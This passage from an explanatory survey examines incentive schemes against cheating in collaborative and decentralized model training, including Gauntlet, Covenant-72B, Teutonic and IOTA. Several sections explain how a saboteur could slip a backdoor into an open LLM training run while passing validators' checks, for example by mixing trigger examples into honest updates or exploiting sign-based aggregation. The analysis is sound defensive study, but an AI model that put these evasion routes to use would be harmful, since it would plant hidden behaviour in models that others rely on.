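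Rival firms may want a good model for themselves and bad ones for everybody else. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, analysed this using a simple task. Each firm calculates an average from its own data, for instance of what customers spend, and sends it to the server. The server returns the average of all the messages. A firm's reward is:

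reward = average squared error of the other firms − λ × own squared error

The number λ measures how much a firm cares about its own accuracy. A firm can add random noise to its message to mislead the others, and because it knows the noise, it can remove the effect from the result it gets back. More noise is therefore always better for the firm, and Dorner and colleagues proved that no stable outcome exists in which everyone's noise stays limited.

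Their remedy is a payment. Each firm pays C times the squared distance between its message and the average of all messages, and the other firms share the money equally. Suppose that one of ten firms adds either +10 or −10 at random:

- The average moves by 1, which raises the other firms' squared error by 1 on average. This is the cheat's gain.
- The cheat's message is now 9 further from the average, which costs it 81 × C.
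- The other nine messages are each 1 further from the average, and the cheat's share of their extra payments is C.

The cheat pays 80 × C for a gain of 1, so cheating loses money if C is above 1/80. For N firms, cheating loses money if C is above 1 / ((N − 1)² − 1). Each firm's best choice is then to be honest as long as the others are, and honest firms' payments cancel out on average. With more than two firms, a firm also does better by joining than by working alone, unless it cares very little about its own accuracy.

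The proof for model training needs stronger assumptions. The loss must have a single minimum and curve upwards steadily around it, participants must use fresh data in every round, and cheats must fix their noise levels in advance. Neural networks don't meet the first condition. Even so, in simulations with a neural network for handwriting and a simpler model for tweets, participants profited most by adding almost no noise when C was large enough. Replacing the average with the median wasn't enough by itself on the handwriting task, because cheats could do as much damage by adding more noise. The analysis of training covers only random noise. A backdoor is a deliberate change in one direction, and the other firms' average error doesn't measure its value to the attacker.

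Dorner and colleagues also propose a version without money, in which the server sends a less accurate result to firms whose messages look suspicious. They later found a mistake in the proof while using a language model to translate it into the proof-checking language Lean. A firm that ignores the server's result and relies only on its own data loses nothing by receiving a bad one, so the penalty doesn't deter it from sending as much noise as it likes. The corrected theorem assumes that every firm makes at least some use of the result.

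### Getting members to use enough data

Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues (2024), in *FACT or Fiction*, address members who want a good model but would rather let others supply the data. In simplified form, each member wants to minimise:

K / (examples used by everyone) + c × (examples it uses itself)

The fraction represents the model's error, and c is the member's cost per example. With K = 1,000,000 and c = 1, a member training alone would use 1,000 examples. If the others already contribute 600, the member does best to add 400, and if they contribute 1,000 or more, it does best to add none.

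FACT adds a penalty that grows the further a member's data use falls below what it would use training alone. When a member uses exactly that amount, leaving out one more example raises the penalty by as much as the member would save. Members who keep to the agreement still pay some penalty, but the server sets it low enough that joining is better than training alone.

The server has to know each member's costs to calculate the right amount. A member who claims that an example costs 4 instead of 1 would have to use only 500 examples. FACT therefore includes a contest. Each member pays the server in advance what it gains by joining. After training, the server puts the members into random groups of three, and the one whose reported cost lies between the other two wins three times the average of the other members' payments. If F is the share of members with costs below the reported one, the chance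 of winning is:

2 × F × (1 − F)

This is highest when F is one half. Bornstein and colleagues assume that members, knowing nothing about one another's costs, expect their own to be in the middle. If so, telling the truth gives them the best chance.

That assumption is doubtful because it implies that every member expects to win half the time, although only one in three can win. A small hospital that knows its data are unusually expensive to collect could improve its chances by reporting a lower cost. The experiments don't test this, because the researchers drew the competing costs from a bell curve centred on each member's true cost. In a test based on hospitals diagnosing skin cancer, members' combined cost of errors and data was nearly 66% lower than if they had trained alone.

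The proofs also assume that everyone's data come from the same source and that nobody is malicious. The penalty depends on how much data a member really uses, which the server can't see, so a consortium would need audits to enforce it.

### Collusion and new identities

FACT rules out collusion by assumption. Dorner and colleagues expect their payments to withstand small groups of colluding firms, but not groups large enough to shift the average. Suppose that ten firms should all report 0, and some of them agree to report 10:

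| Firms reporting 10 | Average | Each colluding firm | Each honest firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Pays 80 × C | Receives 8.9 × C |
| 2 | 2 | Pays 53.3 × C | Receives 13.3 × C |
| 5 | 5 | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| 6 | 6 | Receives 8.9 × C | Pays 13.3 × C |

If six firms collude to cheat, the honest minority ends up paying them. One firm could do the same with six false identities, so a scheme like this needs strict control over who enrols.

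New identities weaken other penalties too. If exclusion costs a participant $500 in future earnings but a new identity costs $25, the real penalty is about $25, plus any deposit. The organiser can make each new identity more expensive by holding back part of a newcomer's earnings until the newcomer has a long record of honest work, but this also puts off honest newcomers. Contracts between named institutions largely avoid the problem, because an institution such as a hospital can't easily rejoin under a new identity.

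### Fines for unusual data

The payments proposed by Dorner and colleagues can be unfair even if everybody is honest. In the earlier example, nine hospitals send +1 and a tenth, which has rare cases, honestly sends −1, so the average is 0.8. After redistribution, the tenth hospital pays 3.2 × C in every round, and the others receive about 0.36 × C each. The proof that payments cancel out on average assumes that nobody can predict whose data will be unusual. A hospital for rare diseases can reliably predict that its own data will be unusual, so it would probably not join.

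In the handwriting simulation, these payments were small. Even at the highest penalty tested, 90% of honest writers paid less than 0.006, while strong noise did damage of 0.042, both measured in units of the model's loss. For tweets, 90% of honest participants paid less than 0.034 and moderate noise did damage of 0.079, so one in ten paid more than 40% of that damage.

Dorner and colleagues recommend keeping C as low as possible and using the payments only between firms with similar data, not for individuals. An organiser could also audit members who send unusual updates and fine only those who fail the audit. A contribution score such as the Shapley value could reward the hospital that the payment scheme fines, because nobody else could have supplied its data.

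## Open training runs that pay anonymous participants

Most of the evidence on penalties comes from calculations and simulations. In a few recent runs, however, organisers paid anonymous strangers real money to train a language model together. The best-documented used Gauntlet, a payment system which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. It works on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in digital tokens. Anyone can register, and nobody checks their name or hardware.

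### How Gauntlet scores an update

In each round, the participants train on public web text and upload their updates. A validator, whose job is to score this work, then takes the following steps:

1. It picks a few participants at random. For each one, it measures the model's loss on random training text before and after applying a scaled-down version of the update. The reduction in loss is the participant's score for the round.
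2. It ranks these participants by score and adjusts their long-term ratings, much as chess players gain or lose rating points.
3. It repeats the loss test on the text that the participant had to use in this round. If the update helped more on this text than on the random text, the participant gets +1, and otherwise −1. The validator keeps a running average of these results.
4. It runs quick checks on many more participants. The update has to arrive on time and in the right format, and a few of the participant's parameters have to match the current model. A participant who fails has their running average multiplied by 0.75.
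5. It multiplies each participant's rating by their running average. This final score determines their pay and whether their update goes into the model.

The ratings are necessary because a participant's loss scores vary a lot from round to round, even when the participant changes nothing. The ranking within a round was more informative, since participants who processed more text tended to rank higher.

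The comparison in step 3 is aimed at free-riders. All updates are public, so a participant could copy somebody else's and still lower the loss. Suppose that an honest update lowers it by 0.010 on random text:

| What the participant does | Reduction on random text | Reduction on assigned text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on the assigned text | 0.010 | 0.014 | +1 |
| Copies that update | 0.010 | 0.009 or 0.011 | −1 or +1, by chance |
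| Trains, then reverses the update | −0.010 | −0.014 | −1 |

An honest participant who gets +1 in 80% of tests has an average of 0.6. A copier's average stays close to zero, and so does their final score, however good their rating is. The same happens to someone who registers ten times and uploads the same update under all ten names, because each name has its own text to train on.

Five failed quick checks in a row, with no loss test in between, shrink a participant's running average to 24% of its earlier value. Under the published formula, however, a failure also moves a negative average closer to zero, which slightly helps participants who are already doing badly.

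Gauntlet lets participants choose how they train, so they can process extra text or find better settings. Lidin and colleagues wanted to reward such improvements, which an auditor replaying prescribed steps would treat as errors. But this freedom also lets participants add their own unchecked text.

### Paying by the squared score

To work out the payments, the validator subtracts the lowest final score from all the others and squares the results. If three participants have scores of 18, 12 and 0, the squares are 324, 144 and 0, so the first gets 69% of the money and the second 31%. Without squaring, they would get 60% and 40%.

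Squaring the scores is meant to discourage people from splitting their computing power between several Sybil identities. Suppose somebody with ten graphics processors would score 10 points above the lowest score under one name. Their share of the money is then proportional to 10² = 100. If they register ten times and each identity scores 1 point above the lowest, their combined share is proportional to only 10.

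This works only if weaker participants have much lower scores. If each of the ten identities still scored 4, the squares would add up to 160 and splitting would pay. Ten identities break even when each scores 1/√10, or about 32%, of the single identity's score. Ratings based on rank needn't fall in proportion to computing power. Lidin and colleagues don't report testing whether splitting was unprofitable in practice.

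### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

The first live run lasted 20,000 rounds. The validators could score five participants per round, and the 15 with the highest final scores had equal weight in the combined update. The finished model did about as well as one the researchers trained in the ordinary way for the same number of steps. For example, both models scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

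During the first half of the run, the loss fell faster than in ordinary training, probably because participants had found ways to process more tokens than the supplied program, which processed about 400,000 per participant in each round. This is good evidence that the payments attracted useful work.

There is less evidence on cheating. In a simulation, a participant who processed twice as much text correctly received a higher rating and one who was three rounds behind received a lower one, but neither was trying to deceive the validator.

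Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet may fail to detect malicious behaviour, and that a participant may do serious damage with a single update before their score falls. An extremely large update could do such damage, so they scale all updates to the same length before combining them. They write that this greatly reduced the impact of faulty and malicious participants, but give no figures.

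After combining the updates, they keep only the sign of the result for each parameter and move the parameter up or down by a fixed step. This limits the damage in any one round, but it can give one participant a lot of influence over parameters for which the other updates add up to almost nothing. In a simplified example, if 14 honest updates add up to +0.02 for a parameter and the fifteenth is −0.05, the total is −0.03 and the parameter moves a full step down. Honest updates are likely to add up to almost nothing for parameters that matter only for a backdoor's rare trigger.

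### Covenant-72B

The same team, by then called Covenant AI, used Gauntlet again for Covenant-72B, which it presented in March 2026. It averaged up to 20 updates per round without reducing them to signs, and scaled them relative to their median length so that none could dominate. The model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The table compares its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with those of other models that Lidin and colleagues tested:

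| Model | Who trained it | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience | Approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with the hardware | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | One organisation | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Meta | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6% |

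Open participation didn't prevent the group from training a useful model. We can't infer much about admission rules from the comparison with the two approved groups, because the models also differed in size, data and training method. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B matches a model from 2023. Its training run used about 160 chips at a time, while runs for the most advanced models use tens or hundreds of thousands.

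It is hard to tell how much cheating Gauntlet stopped. On average, 7.5 of the 24.4 updates submitted in a round went unused. The limit of 20 updates per round explains roughly 4.4 of those, but the other three or so were left out even though there was room for them. Lidin and colleagues mention failed checks, poor quality and suspected copying as reasons, but don't say how common each was. Some of the rejected participants may have been honest people with slow connections.

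There was also no comparable run without the checks or the payments. If few participants tried to cheat, the payments may have deterred the others, or the others may never have wanted to cheat.

### Why a good model can still contain a backdoor

A saboteur could train properly on the assigned text and mix in some examples containing a backdoor trigger. The update would still lower the loss, help most on the assigned text and have a normal length, so Gauntlet would probably pay for it. Ordinary tests such as MMLU wouldn't reveal the backdoor either.

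A single participant supplied about a seventeenth of the average update in Covenant-72B. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier gave conflicting results on whether one participant is enough to plant a backdoor, and fine-tuning is much shorter than training a model from scratch. Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B's knowledge, reasoning and ability to follow instructions, but did not check it for backdoors.

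If somebody discovered a trigger, this run would be easier to investigate than most, because the team published intermediate versions of the model and participants uploaded their updates to cloud storage with reliable timestamps. Investigators could trace the backdoor as described earlier if somebody had kept the updates. The team also fine-tuned the final model on 14.8 billion tokens, but later training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor.

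Validators must deposit tokens that they can lose for dishonest scoring, but the two papers describe no such deposit for the people who do the training. A saboteur who needs only a few rounds therefore has little to lose beyond future pay, which makes the threat of losing money a weak deterrent under the condition given earlier.

The hardware requirement is a bigger barrier. A participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight B200 processors. Cruz, who works on the competing IOTA project, writes in *Orion-100B* that these cost about $50 an hour to rent. That is about $1,200 a day for one identity, although a saboteur who also did useful work would earn some of it back. The requirement makes it expensive to run many false participants, but it also excludes most honest people.

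### When the pay depends on a token

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Jacob Steeves, who co-founded Bittensor and co-wrote the 2025 Gauntlet paper, of secretly controlling the network. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare alleged that Steeves had stopped the flow of new tokens to Covenant's projects and sold tokens to pressure the company. Bittensor's main token, TAO, fell by 15% within two hours.

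Steeves denied this the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that he said he had no power to stop the payments. He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's projects because, he said, the projects were not running. Any sale on Bittensor affects how many new tokens a project receives. He did not answer the broader accusation that he controls the network's upgrades.

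Whoever is right, participants' pay depended on token trading and on decisions by people outside the training run. This matters for deterrence because the threat of exclusion is only as strong as the profit a participant expects to make. A participant who spends $50 an hour on hardware and earns tokens worth $60 would lose $10 an hour if excluded. If the token's price fell by 15%, they would earn $51 for the same work under Gauntlet, and exclusion would cost them only $1 an hour.

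### A contest instead of an average

Covenant AI said it would continue its work elsewhere. From June to August 2026, its former section of Bittensor, Subnet 3, trained a smaller model in a different way. Dendrite Holdings' technical report *Teutonic-I 10B*, with Steeves as first author, describes the method. Participants took the current best model, trained it however they liked and submitted the result as a challenger. The challenger replaced the current model only if it had a clearly lower loss on the same test passages.

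The organisers chose the passages using a number that the blockchain generated for each submission, which makes it hard to prepare for the test. Returning the old model unchanged earns nothing, since it can't beat itself. At a significance level of 0.001, chance should produce about two false winners in 2,163 contests. There were 203 winners, so most of them had probably made a real improvement on the test data.

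The final model has 8.6 billion parameters and scored 75.3% on MMLU, higher than the much larger Covenant-72B. But the participants chose their own training data, and Dendrite Holdings does not document whether it included benchmark questions. The best version was the 191st winner, so the last 12 winners apparently passed the test without improving on it overall.

The contest protects less against backdoors than Gauntlet does. A winner supplies the whole model, so no honest updates dilute a backdoor, and later challengers inherit it when they train from that model. Their training may weaken the backdoor, but the test does not check for it. Teutonic plans to use the network to train a 110-billion-parameter model next, and published an untrained starting version in August 2026.

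### IOTA and the attacks on its launch

IOTA, another project on Bittensor, divides the model into slices so that participants need much less hardware. According to *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025), the system relies on a validator that picks a participant at random, repeats part of their work and compares the results. Participants don't know when a validator is checking their work, and each unit that passes earns a fixed amount.

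Paying participants only for work that a validator has checked and accepted can deter free-riding without any fine. Someone who works honestly half the time saves half the cost but also loses half the expected pay, so they do best to work all the time as long as the expected pay exceeds the cost. A saboteur can still behave honestly in most periods and attack in one, hoping that no validator is checking.

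IOTA also checks how participants average their parameters. Suppose participants A, B, C and D all hold the same slice. They form six pairs, so the system divides the slice into six pieces and gives one to each pair. Both members of a pair average their piece separately, and their results should match. If D falsifies its averages, it will disagree with A, B and C, while those three agree with one another. But this only checks the averaging, so if D uploads bad parameters, both members of every pair will average the same bad numbers and agree.

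A third method, CLASP, would look for participants whose involvement coincides with unusually high losses. Quinque and colleagues tested it only in a simple simulation and left it out of the first release. CLASP would also miss a backdoor that doesn't raise the ordinary loss.

In June 2025, the team opened training of a 15-billion-parameter model to anyone. Cruz writes that the system "fell over almost immediately" because of overload and adversarial attacks. This is a rare first-hand report that strangers attack open training runs, but Cruz doesn't describe the attacks or say how much of the failure they caused.

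The team went back to a model a tenth of the size and ran hundreds of controlled experiments. Its Orion-100B run in 2026 then used 48 rented processors in five US data centres and lasted about two days. The run showed that the technology could handle a much larger model, but it did not show that the incentives worked, because there were no untrusted participants. Cruz lists open participation among the next steps. A smaller public system, Train at Home, already accepts volunteers' machines.

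### Approved members and gatekeepers

Other projects avoided most of these problems by choosing who could take part. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes one such run, which grew from 4 to 14 groups of machines over 42 days. The run was still exposed to accidents, and when 4 of 12 groups dropped out at once, training became unstable and the team had to return to a saved version.

Its successor moved to reinforcement learning, in which participants contribute a model's answers. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC, which fingerprints the computation behind an answer so that others can check it. Checking this computation is easier than checking training, because the participant only runs a given model.

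Nous Research also started its Psyche network with approved participants. *Democratizing AI* describes its plan to give several participants the same work and compare their updates. One measure counts the parameters that both updates change, and others measure how much the values differ. As with other replays, it is hard to decide how much difference to allow, since a loose limit would let attackers influence the model a little in every round. Nous Research writes that a practical way to verify the work "is still an open problem".

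The Agora run let strangers join but reserved the most sensitive tasks for the organisers. Contributors sent in their parameters, and only machines belonging to the company, Pluralis, averaged them. A newcomer with an outdated copy of the model also had to wait 500 steps before its parameters counted. Avraham and colleagues report that the loss stayed close to that of a centralised run, even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. These precautions mainly prevent accidents and interference with the averaging. They don't establish whether a contributor's parameters come from honest training, the kind of problem SENTINEL's verifiers address.

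### Why the method doesn't carry over to private data

Gauntlet's test for copied and skipped work requires the validator to have the text assigned to each participant. A hospital can't give a validator its patients' records, so the validator couldn't compare assigned data with random data. If the hospital chose the test records itself, it could choose ones that made its update look good.

The loss test would also be unfair to hospitals with unusual patients. In the open runs, everyone trains on similar web text, so a useful update should lower the loss on a random sample. Lidin and colleagues also rely on this similarity when they scale all updates to the same length. If an update from the hospital with rare cases slightly raised the loss on other hospitals' patients, Gauntlet would rank it low, pay little for it and probably leave it out of the model.

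Gauntlet makes every update public so that validators can score it and participants can combine the selected updates themselves. This reveals little that isn't already public when the training data is web text, but if the data were medical records, anyone on the network could use the updates for the reconstruction attacks described earlier.
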